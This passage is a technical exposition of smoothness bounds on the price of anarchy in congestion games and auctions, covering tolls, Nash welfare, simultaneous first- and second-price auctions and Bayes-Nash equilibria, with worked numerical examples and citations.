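The best smoothness bound is the smallest $p$ for which some $z$ satisfies all these inequalities. They are linear in $p$ and $z$, so this is a linear program, and it has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual problem is to find the distribution over outcomes with the highest expected social cost, relative to the optimum, subject to one condition:

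$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\Big].$$

Nadav and Roughgarden call such a distribution an average coarse correlated equilibrium. Some players may regret not having played $s_i^*$, as long as all players' regrets sum to zero or less. For every cost game, the worst ratio over these distributions equals the best smoothness bound.

The theorem strengthens smoothness bounds by showing that they hold even if some players learn badly, provided others do well enough to compensate. It also shows that the bounds are limited, because the distribution that determines them may be one that no group of self-interested players would sustain.

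In a slightly simplified version of Nadav and Roughgarden's example, a heavy job of weight 2 and a light job of weight 1 each choose one of two machines. A job's cost is its weight times the machine's delay. The delay equals the load, except that machine 2 has a delay of 4 when both jobs use it. The best plans put the jobs on different machines, at a total cost of $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. Let $s^*$ be the plan with the heavy job on machine 1 and the light job on machine 2.

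Suppose both jobs use machine 2 with probability 5/9, for a total cost of 12. Otherwise, the heavy job uses machine 2 and the light job uses machine 1, for a total cost of 5. If the heavy job always used machine 1 instead, it would save 4 in the first case and lose 2 in the second, for an average saving of 4/3. If the light job always used machine 2, it would gain nothing in the first case and lose 3 in the second, for an average loss of 4/3. These regrets cancel, so the condition holds. The expected total cost is 80/9, which is $16/9 \approx 1.78$ times the optimum. This ratio is the best smoothness bound for the game, even though a self-interested heavy job would move to machine 1.

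To exclude such cases, Nadav and Roughgarden gave each player its own weight $z_i \ge 0$:

$$p\,C(s^*) + \sum_i z_i\big[C_i(s) - C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\big] \ge C(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each bracket is at most zero on average, so the expected social cost is at most $p\,C(s^*)$. With a weight of 23/24 for the heavy job and 5/12 for the light one, the bound falls to $49/30 \approx 1.63$. If machine 2 had a delay of 100 instead of 4 when shared, the smoothness bound would be about 21, while the refined bound would stay below 1.8.

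The refined condition covers pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but its bound is still not quite exact for coarse correlated equilibria. It uses only the fact that players can't gain by switching to $s_i^*$, although in a coarse correlated equilibrium they can't gain by switching to any other fixed strategy either. Duality gives an exact bound if each strategy of each player has its own weight. In the example with two jobs, this bound is $113/75 \approx 1.51$, which the game's mixed equilibrium attains. The pure equilibria separate the jobs and are optimal.

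Weighting players separately brings no improvement in symmetric games, such as parallel links, where everyone has the same strategies and only the number of users of each strategy matters.

### Players who can split their traffic

Some players control a lot of traffic and can divide it among several routes, as a delivery company does with its vans. *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games* (Roughgarden and Schoppmann, 2015) characterises the worst-case price of anarchy for such players.

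The three-player game with a ratio of 5/2 shows why ordinary smoothness is too weak here. Suppose each player has one unit of traffic and may split it between the small and the large strategy. When everyone plays large, a player who moved all of its traffic to the small strategy would still have a cost of 5/2, but moving half would reduce that cost to 15/8. Everyone playing large is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but the smoothness inequality must still hold for that outcome, so no smoothness bound for this game can be below 5/2.

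Local smoothness considers only a small shift from $s_i$ towards $s_i^*$. It requires that players can make such gradual shifts and that their costs are differentiable. Write $\nabla_i C_i(s)$ for the rates at which player $i$'s cost rises as it sends more traffic over each resource. The game is locally $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if

$$\sum_i \big[C_i(s) + \nabla_i C_i(s) \cdot (s_i^* - s_i)\big] \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s).$$

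At an equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by a small shift, so each product $\nabla_i C_i(s) \cdot (s_i^* - s_i)$ is at least zero. The left side of the inequality is therefore at least $C(s)$, which gives the usual bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. If each player's cost is convex in its own traffic, the left side is never larger than that of the ordinary smoothness inequality, because a tangent to a convex curve never lies above the curve. Every pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ that satisfies ordinary smoothness therefore satisfies this condition too.

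With affine costs, the pair $(1, 1/3)$ works and gives a bound of 3/2. Take a resource whose cost equals its load, and let player $i$ send $f_i$ over it now and $f_i^*$ in the plan, with totals $f$ and $f^*$. The resource contributes

$$f f^* + \sum_i f_i(f_i^* - f_i)$$

to the left side. Each term of the sum is at most $\tfrac14 (f_i^*)^2$, so the sum is at most $\tfrac14 (f^*)^2$. The product $f f^*$ is at most $\tfrac34 (f^*)^2 + \tfrac13 f^2$. Together they give at most $(f^*)^2 + \tfrac13 f^2$, as required.

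The improved bound applies to a smaller set of equilibria. It covers pure, mixed and correlated equilibria, but not coarse correlated ones. The proof requires that a player can't gain by moving slightly from its recommended strategy $s_i$ towards $s_i^*$. The correlated equilibrium condition guarantees this. The coarse correlated condition rules out gains only from switching to a fixed strategy, and this move isn't fixed because it depends on the recommendation. For the same reason, ordinary low regret is not enough for learners to inherit the bound. They need low regret in the stricter sense that leads to correlated equilibria.

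In *Pathwise Smooth Splittable Congestion Games and Inefficiency*, Raimondo (2019) later treated smoothness and local smoothness as special cases of a more general condition.

### Objectives that are not the sum of the players' costs

Tolls cause a different problem by pushing the sum of the players' costs above the social cost. The first step of the ordinary proof replaces the social cost with this larger sum, and the later steps never subtract the difference. Chandan and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is too high whenever the sum exceeds the social cost in every outcome. If rebates push the sum below the social cost, the ordinary method gives no bound.

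Their generalised inequality, already introduced for tolls, avoids this by comparing what each player would pay after switching with what it pays now. For payoffs it reads

$$\sum_i \big[\Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - \Pi_i(s)\big] + W(s) \ge \lambda\,W(s^*) - \mu\,W(s),$$

and the bound is again $(1+\mu)/\lambda$. The payoffs no longer have to sum to $W(s)$ or less.

In the linear program that Chandan and colleagues use for congestion games, let $C_e(x)$ be the total delay on a resource with $x$ users and $F_e(x)$ what each user pays, including any toll. Suppose $x$ players use the resource at equilibrium, $y$ use it in the plan, and $z$ use it in both. With $\nu = 1/\lambda$ and $\rho = (1-\mu)/\lambda$, the program maximises $\rho$ subject to

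$$C_e(y) - \rho\,C_e(x) + \nu\big[(x-z)F_e(x) - (y-z)F_e(x+1)\big] \ge 0$$

for every type of resource and every possible $x$, $y$ and $z$. The price of anarchy is exactly $1/\rho$. Keeping track of $z$ matters when there are few players. With two players and affine costs, the program gives the correct value of 2, while an earlier program that ignored the overlap gave 5/2.

In the earlier example, where delay equals load and the toll equals the delay a driver causes to others, $C_e(x) = x^2$ and $F_e(x) = 2x - 1$. Two constraints determine the answer, both with $y = 1$ and $z = 0$:

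- $x = 1$ requires $\rho \le 1 - 2\nu$.
- $x = 2$ requires $\rho \le (1+\nu)/4$.

The lines cross at $\nu = \rho = 1/3$, which again gives a price of anarchy of 3. Ordinary smoothness requires $y(2x+1) \le \lambda y^2 + \mu x^2$ for all loads. The best pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ is $(17/5, 2/5)$, which gives a bound of $17/3 \approx 5.67$, nearly twice the true value.

A modified program finds the tolls that minimise the price of anarchy. Chandan and colleagues computed these results for up to 100 players and delays that are polynomials of a given degree:

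| Degree | No tolls | Toll equal to delay caused | Best constant toll | Best toll that varies with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.45 |

Charging drivers for the delay they cause makes every equilibrium optimal when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, but it raises the worst-case loss at every degree in the table when each driver's share is not negligible. Even a constant toll does much better if it is well chosen.

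Relying on the ordinary bound can also lead a designer to choose the wrong rule. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) studies agents, such as robots, that choose which targets to cover. Welfare is the total value of the targets that at least one agent covers, and the designer decides how much credit each agent gets when several cover the same target. If the designer splits the credit equally, the price of anarchy is 2. Another rule gives each agent about 42% of a target's value when two cover it and about 25% when three do. This lowers the price of anarchy to $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$, because agents have less reason to crowd onto the same target. But ordinary smoothness gives no bound below 2 for any rule, and by that bound equal splitting is the best.

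Generalised smoothness still covers all four kinds of equilibrium. Its bound is exact for average coarse correlated equilibria if we measure the average regret with the players' own costs, including tolls.

### Payoffs without a common scale

The best generalised bound stays the same if we multiply all players' payoffs by the same factor or add a constant to any one player's payoff, but it can change if we multiply only one player's payoffs. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, argue that this is a problem for the price of anarchy itself. In standard utility theory, a player's choices between gambles determine its utility only up to a choice of zero and unit. Changing one player's unit leaves every equilibrium unchanged but changes the sum of utilities.

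In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, and the best total comes from both cooperating, so the price of anarchy is $6/4 = 3/2$. Tripling player 1's payoffs gives neither player a reason to behave differently, so both still defect, and their total becomes $6 + 2 = 8$. But the best total is now $12 + 1 = 13$, reached when player 1 defects alone, so the price of anarchy rises to $13/8$.

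Shilov and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a product known as Nash welfare,

$$W(s) = \prod_i \Pi_i(s)^{p_i},$$

where the weights $p_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and payoffs are gains over a baseline in which a player gets nothing. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant multiplies $W$ by the same amount in every outcome, so ratios don't change. With equal weights, the ratio in the dilemma is $3/2$ in any units.

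A game is $(\Lambda,\lambda)$-multiplicatively smooth, with $\Lambda \ge 1$ and $0 < \lambda \le 1$, if for every two outcomes

$$\prod_i \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})^{p_i} \ge \frac1\Lambda\, W(s^*)^{\lambda}\, W(s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The exponents on the right sum to 1 so that a change of units affects both sides equally. At a pure equilibrium, $W(s)$ is at least the left side, and rearranging shows that the price of anarchy is at most $\Lambda^{1/\lambda}$. The bound can be loose. In the dilemma, a player who cooperates alone gets only 1, so the best bound this method gives is 3, twice the true ratio.

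For pure equilibria, any valid pair gives a bound, but Shilov and colleagues extend the bound to coarse correlated equilibria only when $\lambda = 1$. They define the welfare of a random outcome as the product of the players' expected payoffs. By Hölder's inequality, this product is at least the expected value of the product, as the proof requires. When $\lambda < 1$, the right side also contains the welfare of the current outcome. The proof would then require a lower bound on the average of $W(s)^{1-\lambda}$, but the same kind of inequality gives only an upper bound.

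The welfare of a random outcome is computed here from the players' expected payoffs, but it could also be defined as the average welfare of the possible outcomes. If a coin toss decides which of the two players in the dilemma defects alone, each expects 2.5, so the first definition gives a welfare of 2.5 and the second gives 2.

The case $\lambda = 1$ is enough for games in which each player chooses one resource and a resource's payoff falls as its load grows. If the payoff is a sum of terms that fall no faster than $1/x^d$ with load $x$, and players are weighted by the load they add, the price of anarchy is at most $2^d$. To prove this, suppose a resource has current load $k$ and planned load $o$. After one player switches to it, its load is at most $k + o$, which is $1 + k/o$ times the planned load, so the player keeps at least a fraction $(1 + k/o)^{-d}$ of its planned payoff. Weighted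 by planned load, the factors $1 + k/o$ average at most 2, because the current loads sum to no more than the planned ones. Their weighted geometric mean cannot exceed this average, so the weighted product of the fractions is at least $2^{-d}$.

This bound limits the loss of Nash welfare but not the loss of total payoff. When all payoffs are in the same currency and the planner cares about the total, the sum is still the natural measure.

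## How is smoothness used for auctions?

Bidders in an auction do have payoffs in a common currency, because they pay in money. A bidder who wins something worth $v$ to them and pays $p$ has a utility of $v - p$. The payment lowers the bidder's utility and raises the seller's revenue by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total. Let $b$ be the profile of bids, $u_i(b)$ the utility of bidder $i$ and $R(b)$ the seller's revenue. Then welfare is

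$$W(b) = \sum_i u_i(b) + R(b),$$

which equals the total value that the winners place on what they win. A high price does no harm by itself. An auction loses welfare only when an item goes to someone who values it less than another bidder does, or to nobody.

### An inequality with revenue in it

The smoothness inequality for payoff games subtracts a multiple of current welfare on its right side. In an auction, the main obstacle to a bidder who wants the item a planner would give them is the item's current price, which the seller collects. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, therefore subtracted a multiple of revenue instead. Write $\mathrm{OPT}$ for the highest possible welfare. An auction is a $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth mechanism if, whatever the bidders' valuations, each bidder $i$ has a bid $b_i^*$, possibly a random one, such that for every profile $b$

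$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT} - \mu \cdot R(b).$$

The bids $b_i^*$ may depend on the valuations but not on $b$. At a pure equilibrium $b$, no bidder gains by switching to $b_i^*$, so

$$W(b) = \sum_i u_i(b) + R(b) \ge \sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) + R(b) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + (1-\mu)\,R(b).$$

If $\mu \le 1$, the last term is not negative, and we can drop it to get $W(b) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$. If $\mu > 1$, we use the fact that bidders can stay out of the auction, so none of them has negative utility at equilibrium and revenue is at most $W(b)$. Then $W(b) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT} - (\mu - 1)W(b)$, which rearranges to $\mu W(b) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$. In both cases the price of anarchy is at most

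$$\frac{\max(1, \mu)}{\lambda}.$$

Because $b_i^*$ does not depend on $b$, the bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria by taking expectations and to no-regret bidders by averaging over rounds, as in other games.

When $\mu = 1$, the new inequality is the old one applied to a game that includes the seller as an extra player with no choices. Moving $R(b)$ to the left side leaves only $\lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$ on the right, so the enlarged game is $(\lambda, 0)$-smooth. For other values of $\mu$ the two conditions differ, because the old one also involves the bidders' current utilities, which can be negative when a bidder bids too much.

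### One item in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so revenue is the highest bid. Let $v$ be the highest value any bidder has for the item, so that $\mathrm{OPT} = v$. In the smoothness proof, everyone except the bidder with this value switches to a bid of 0. This can't give them negative utility, so we only need to analyze the highest-value bidder's switch.

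Suppose this bidder switches to bidding $v/2$. If they win, their utility is $v/2$. If they lose, their utility is 0, but someone else must have bid at least $v/2$, so $v/2 - R(b)$ is at most 0. Either way, their utility is at least $v/2 - R(b)$. The auction is therefore $(1/2, 1)$-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most 2. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) use this argument to introduce the method in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*.

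A random bid gives a better bound. Let the highest-value bidder draw a bid $x$ between 0 and $(1 - 1/e)v$ with density $1/(v - x)$. This is a valid density because

$$\int_0^{(1-1/e)v} \frac{dx}{v-x} = \ln\frac{v}{v/e} = 1.$$

If the highest of the other bids is $p$, the bidder wins whenever $x > p$ and then earns $v - x$. The density cancels this factor, so the expected utility is

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v-x)\cdot\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx = \Big(1 - \frac1e\Big)v - p.$$

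If $p$ is above the range of the random bid, the bidder never wins and earns 0, which is more than this formula gives. Since $p \le R(b)$, the auction is $(1 - 1/e, 1)$-smooth, and the price of anarchy is at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to the bidder, and let the total be the bidder's utility plus the highest rival bid. A fixed bid of 5 loses to a rival bid of 5.01, so the bidder earns nothing and the total is only 5.01. With the random bid, the expected total is 6.32 for every highest rival bid up to 6.32, and higher for larger rival bids.

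No other choice of bid guarantees more than 6.32. Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues (2013), in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions*, found the rival who holds every bidder to this total. The rival bids at most $x$ with probability

$$F(x) = \frac{v}{e(v-x)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v,$$

which includes a probability of $1/e$ of bidding 0. A bid of $x$ in this range wins with probability $F(x)$ and earns $v - x$, for an expected utility of $v/e$ whatever $x$ is, and higher bids earn less. The rival's average bid is $(1 - 2/e)v$. With $v = 10$, the two parts are 3.68 and 2.64, which again add up to 6.32.

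The same approach works for the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, as in a contest where everyone spends effort but not everyone wins. Let the highest-value bidder draw a bid uniformly between 0 and their value $v$. The average payment is $v/2$, and the bid beats a rival bid of $p$ with probability $(v-p)/v$, so the expected utility is at least $v/2 - p$. The all-pay auction is therefore $(1/2, 1)$-smooth and has a price of anarchy of at most 2. The proof only has to consider fixed bids, even though the auction has no pure equilibria.

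### Many auctions at once

Online markets run many auctions at the same time, and a bidder's value for one item often depends on which others they win. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if every auction is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth and bidders' valuations are fractionally subadditive, meaning that each is the maximum of several additive valuations, then the combination of all the auctions is also $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth. The bound on efficiency loss that smoothness gives for a single auction therefore also holds for all of them together.

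For example, suppose bidder 1 needs only one of two items, A and B. A is worth 6, B is worth 4, and both together are worth 6. This valuation is the maximum of two additive valuations, one with A at 6 and B at 0, and the other with A at 0 and B at 4. Every submodular valuation that never falls as the bidder gets more items can be written as a maximum of additive valuations.

The proof replaces each complicated valuation with an additive one.

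1. Fix an optimal allocation. For each bidder, choose the additive valuation that attains the maximum on the items the bidder gets in that allocation. It agrees with the bidder's true valuation on those items and never exceeds it on any other set.
2. In each auction, treat the bidders as if the chosen additive valuations were their real ones. Smoothness of that auction supplies a bid for each of them.
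3. Let each bidder switch to these bids in all the auctions at once. Their true utility is at least the sum of their utilities under the additive valuation, because true value is never lower than additive value.
4. Add the smoothness inequalities for all the auctions. The revenues add up to total revenue. The optimal welfares of the separate auctions add up to at least $\mathrm{OPT}$, since the optimal allocation is worth exactly $\mathrm{OPT}$ under the additive valuations.

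For example, suppose bidder 2 also needs only one item, and values A at 5 and B at 1. The best allocation gives B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, for a welfare of $4 + 5 = 9$. The additive valuation chosen for bidder 1 is therefore 4 for B and 0 for A, and the one chosen for bidder 2 is 5 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the current bids are as follows.

| | Bid on A | Bid on B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
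| Bidder 2 | 1 | 1 |

Bidder 1 wins A, bidder 2 wins B, welfare is $6 + 1 = 7$ and revenue is 4. With the half-value bids, bidder 1 would switch to bidding 2 on B and nothing on A, winning B and earning $4 - 2 = 2$. Bidder 2 would switch to bidding 2.5 on A and nothing on B, losing both items and earning 0. Their total of 2 exceeds the $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 - 4 = 0.5$ that smoothness requires. With the random bids, bidder 1 would earn $2.53 - 1 = 1.53$ on average and bidder 2 would earn $3.16 - 3 = 0.16$. The sum is 1.69, exactly the required $0.632 \cdot 9 - 4$.

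So the bound of 1.58 holds for any number of simultaneous first-price auctions with such valuations. Nobody has to coordinate the sellers, and each bidder submits one bid per item instead of one for every possible set of items.

The first step of the proof fails if items are worth more together than apart. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 and a single shoe is worth nothing. An additive valuation that never exceeds the true one must assign 0 to each shoe, and therefore 0 to the pair. The guarantee fails too, because a bidder who tries for both shoes risks paying for only one. With many such complementary items, simultaneous first-price auctions can have mixed equilibria with less than 1% of the optimal welfare. Roughgarden proved in 2014 that if valuations are unrestricted, no auction format can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum at every approximate equilibrium unless the number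 of bids per bidder grows exponentially with the number of items.

Subadditive valuations lie between these cases. Under them, two sets of items are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This class is larger than the fractionally subadditive one, and the known smoothness bounds for it grow with the logarithm of the number of items. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) replaced them with a constant bound of 2 for first-price auctions. Its proof uses switches that depend on the equilibrium, so it is not a smoothness proof.

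Running the auctions one after another weakens the bound. If each bidder's value is that of the best item they win, a sequence of $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth auctions is $(\lambda, \mu + 1)$-smooth, so the first-price bound doubles to about 3.16. The extra 1 arises because a bidder waiting for the planned item must bid as before until it comes up, and the payments bidders make while waiting can total as much as the current revenue. To let bidders bid as before, Syrgkanis and Tardos allow $b_i^*$ to depend on bidder $i$'s own current strategy. As with local smoothness, the bound then covers correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated ones.

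### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a best response whatever the others do, and if everyone does it, the outcome is optimal. But the auction also has very bad equilibria, so it is not a smooth mechanism.

Suppose the item is worth 1 to Ann and 100 to Bob. Ann bids 100 and Bob bids 0, so Ann wins and pays nothing. Bob could win only by paying 100, which would gain him nothing, so this is an equilibrium with a price of anarchy of 100. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the loss as large as we like. The smoothness inequality fails here because revenue is 0 even though Bob faces a price of 100. In a first-price auction, Ann would pay her bid of 100, so revenue would equal the price Bob faces.

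The repair is to count the winning bids as well as the revenue. Let $B(b)$ be the most that the winners could have had to pay for what they won, given their own bids. In a second-price auction, this is the sum of the winning bids. Syrgkanis and Tardos call an auction weakly $(\lambda, \mu_1, \mu_2)$-smooth if

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ge \lambda \cdot \mathrm{OPT} - \mu_1 R(b) - \mu_2 B(b).$$

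They then assume that bidders do not overbid, meaning that the expected value of $B(b)$ at equilibrium is at most expected welfare. With this assumption, the earlier proof gives a price of anarchy of at most

$$\frac{\mu_2 + \max(1, \mu_1)}{\lambda}.$$

A single-item second-price auction is weakly $(1, 0, 1)$-smooth, which gives a bound of 2. This follows from the switch in the earlier two-bidder example, where the highest-value bidder bids their full value. Weak smoothness carries over to simultaneous auctions, so the same bound holds for any number of second-price auctions when bidders have fractionally subadditive valuations. For subadditive valuations, *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* proves a bound of 4, also assuming that bidders don't overbid.

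The assumption that bidders don't bid above their value is reasonable in a single second-price auction. Ann's bid of 100 is hard to justify there, because bidding 1 would never do worse and would sometimes save her from a loss. But when several second-price auctions run at once, bidding above one's value is not always a dominated strategy. Syrgkanis and Tardos point to equilibria without dominated strategies whose efficiency loss exceeds any constant, even though each bidder wants only one item. There may also be no equilibrium that satisfies the assumption, and then the bound doesn't apply to any equilibrium.

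### Where is 1.58 exact?

The exact loss in first-price auctions depends on the kind of equilibrium. When all valuations are common knowledge, pure equilibria are optimal whenever they exist, even with many items. If each bidder wants only one item, this holds because each could win their item in the optimal allocation by bidding slightly more than its current price. These switches would earn the bidders $\mathrm{OPT} - R(b)$ in total. The argument fails when prices are random, because bidders can't reliably bid just above them.

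The survey by Roughgarden and colleagues gives an example with two bidders and two items. Each bidder values either item at 1, has no use for a second one and may bid on only one. Each picks an item at random and bids at most $x$ with probability $x/(1-x)$, for $x$ up to $\tfrac12$. A bid of $x$ wins if the rival picks the other item or bids less on the same one, which happens with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{2(1-x)}.$$

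The expected utility is $\tfrac12$ for every bid in the range, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Half the time, both bidders pick the same item and the other is wasted. Expected welfare is 3/2 and the optimum is 2, so the ratio is 4/3. With $n$ bidders and $n$ items, the ratio tends to 1.58 as $n$ grows. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber analysed this auction in 1979, two decades before the price of anarchy was defined.

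The equilibrium depends on the rule that each bidder may bid on only one item. Without it, a bidder could bid a penny on each item and always win the one that the rival ignored. Christodoulou and colleagues found an example that doesn't need the rule. In its smallest version, four items form a two-by-two square. Bidder 1 gets a value of 1 from the first item won in each row and nothing from a second item in the same row. Bidder 2 values the items in the same way, but by column.

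Bidder 1 picks a column at random and makes the same bid on both of its items, while bidder 2 does the same with a row. They draw their bids from the same distribution as before. In any row, bidder 2's bids on the two items are equal, so bidder 1 gains nothing by spreading bids across the row. The chosen column and row cover three of the four items, and the fourth is wasted. Giving each bidder one of the square's diagonals would use all four, so the ratio is again 4/3. With $n$ bidders and a grid of $n$ dimensions, the ratio is

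$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-1/n)^n},$$

which is about 1.54 for ten bidders and tends to $e/(e-1)$. The valuations are submodular, so 1.58 is exact for mixed equilibria of simultaneous auctions with submodular valuations.

For a single item, mixed equilibria are optimal. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) proved in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that correlated equilibria are too. Coarse correlated equilibria can be worse than optimal by the full factor of 1.58. Syrgkanis gave the first example of this in *Efficiency of Mechanisms in Complex Markets* (2014).

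We can build such an equilibrium from the worst-case rival described earlier. The item is worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Carl. A mediator draws $x$ from $F$ with $v = 1$, and both bid $x$. Carl wins the tie if $x = 0$, which has probability $1/e \approx 0.37$, and Alice wins it otherwise, with probability 0.63. She pays 0.26 on average, so her expected utility is 0.37, and no fixed bid would earn her more against Carl's bids. Carl never pays, and he can't gain by bidding differently because the item is worth nothing to him. Welfare is 0.63 and the optimum is 1, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.58.

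Carl often bids more than the item is worth to him and avoids a loss only because Alice wins those ties. Feldman and colleagues showed that if nobody bids above their value, the worst ratio for coarse correlated equilibria of a single auction falls to about 1.23, and that this bound is tight. With many items, ruling out overbidding does not improve the bound of 1.58 for fractionally subadditive valuations.

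The exact worst-case ratios for first-price auctions, with overbidding allowed, are:

| Items and valuations | Pure | Mixed | Correlated | Coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Many items, submodular | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Many items, subadditive | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pure equilibria reach the smoothness bound in congestion games, but in simultaneous first-price auctions the bound is exact only when bidders randomise. For a single item with independent private values, *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that the exact price of anarchy is about 1.16.

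### Splitting the loss in two

A smoothness proof gives one number for the whole loss. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, separates it into a part due to bidders' uncertainty and a part due to the auction's rules. The split applies to auctions in which winners pay their bids and each bidder either gets what they want or gets nothing. Let $\hat B_i$ be the average bid that bidder $i$ would have to beat in order to win. The first condition concerns the bidder's own problem:

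$$u_i + \hat B_i \ge \eta\, v_i.$$

A bidder who knows exactly what they have to beat satisfies this with $\eta = 1$, because they either win at that price or face a price above their value. If the bid to beat is random, the random-bid argument gives $\eta = 1 - 1/e$. The second condition concerns how well the auction turns competition into revenue. For any set of bidders who could all win together, expected revenue must satisfy

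$$R \ge \kappa \sum_i \hat B_i,$$

where the sum is over that set and $\kappa \le 1$. Adding the first condition over the bidders who win in the optimal allocation, and then applying the second, gives a price of anarchy of at most $1/(\eta\kappa)$.

In a first-price auction of one item, $\kappa = 1$, because only one bidder can win and a bidder only has to beat the highest competing bid. The whole factor of 1.58 therefore comes from uncertainty about what others will bid.

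An auction of packages can lose far more welfare, even without uncertainty. Suppose 100 bidders each want a different item, which they value at 1, and two large bidders each want only the full set of 100 items, which they also value at 1. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total. If the large bidders bid 1 and the small ones bid 0, one large bidder wins everything. A small bidder acting alone would have to bid 1, its full value, to displace the winner, so nobody can gain by changing their bid. Welfare is 1 and the optimum is 100. Each of the 100 small bidders faces a price of 1, but the seller collects only 1 in total, so $\kappa = 1/100$.

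The auctioneer can reduce this loss by ranking bids by their size divided by the square root of the number of items wanted, then accepting each in turn if its items are still available. A bid of 1 for all 100 items then ties with a bid of 0.1 for one item. A small bidder can win by bidding 0.11, so the bad equilibrium disappears. With $m$ items, this rule raises $\kappa$ from $1/m$ to $1/\sqrt m$. For 100 items, the bound on the price of anarchy falls from 158 to 15.8, or from 100 to 10 for pure equilibria. Dütting and Kesselheim showed in 2015 that if winners pay their bids, no other rule for choosing winners can improve $\kappa$ by more than a constant factor.

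## Does the bound survive when players do not know each other's valuations?

In a real auction, bidders rarely know what an item is worth to their rivals. The smoothness proofs for auctions let each bidder's switch $b_i^*$ depend on everyone's valuations, which is a problem if bidders know only their own. The bounds still hold as long as the bidders' private information is independent.

### Private types and Bayes-Nash equilibrium

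A player's type $t_i$ is whatever the others can't see about its payoffs, such as its valuation in an auction or its destination in a road network. All players know the prior, which is the probability distribution that the type comes from, but the others know nothing more about the type. (In type-dependent smoothness, "type" instead means how much a bidder minds paying.)

A strategy $\beta_i$ is now a rule that gives an action for each type the player might have. A profile of such rules is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no type of any player can gain on average by acting differently:

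$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi_i(t_i; \beta(t)) \mid t_i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\Pi_i(t_i; a_i', \beta_{-i}(t_{-i})) \mid t_i\big] \quad \text{for every } i, t_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

The price of anarchy compares expected welfare at the worst such equilibrium with the expected welfare of a planner who sees all the types.

Suppose two bidders have independent values for one item, both uniform between 0 and 1, in a first-price auction. If one bidder always bids half their value, the other, with value $v$, wins with probability $2b$ by bidding $b \le \tfrac12$ and earns $(v-b)\cdot 2b$ on average. This is largest at $b = v/2$, so both bidding half their value is an equilibrium. The bidder with the higher value always wins in this equilibrium, so no welfare is lost.

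Suppose instead that the second bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 2, a case William Vickrey solved in 1961. The weaker bidder faces tougher competition and bids more aggressively. At a value of 1, the weaker bidder bids 2/3 and the stronger bidder only about 0.43. The item therefore sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less, although the optimal welfare is only about 1.02 times the equilibrium welfare. As Roughgarden and colleagues point out, most auctions with unequal bidders have no such formula for the equilibrium bids, so a bound that doesn't require solving for the equilibrium is useful.

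### Sampling the other players

With several items, the item a planner would give a bidder depends on what the others want. In the earlier example, two bidders each need one of two items, and bidder 1 values A at 6 and B at 4. Suppose bidder 2 still values B at 1, but now values A at either 5 or 1 with equal probability. If bidder 2 values A at 5, bidder 1 should get B, as before. If bidder 2 values A at 1, bidder 1 should get A. The smoothness proof requires bidder 1 to bid half their value on the item the planner would give them, but bidder 1 can't tell which item that is without knowing bidder 2's value for A.

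A player who does not know the others' types can draw imaginary ones from the prior and play its part in the optimum for that draw. Bidder 1 would toss a coin and bid either 3 on A or 2 on B. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira used this idea for second-price auctions in 2008. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) and *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) use it to prove general theorems.

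Let $a^*(t)$ be an optimal profile of actions for the types $t$, and let $W(t; a)$ be the welfare when players of types $t$ take the actions $a$. Roughgarden's condition is that, for every two type profiles $t$ and $w$ and every $a$ that players of types $w$ could choose,
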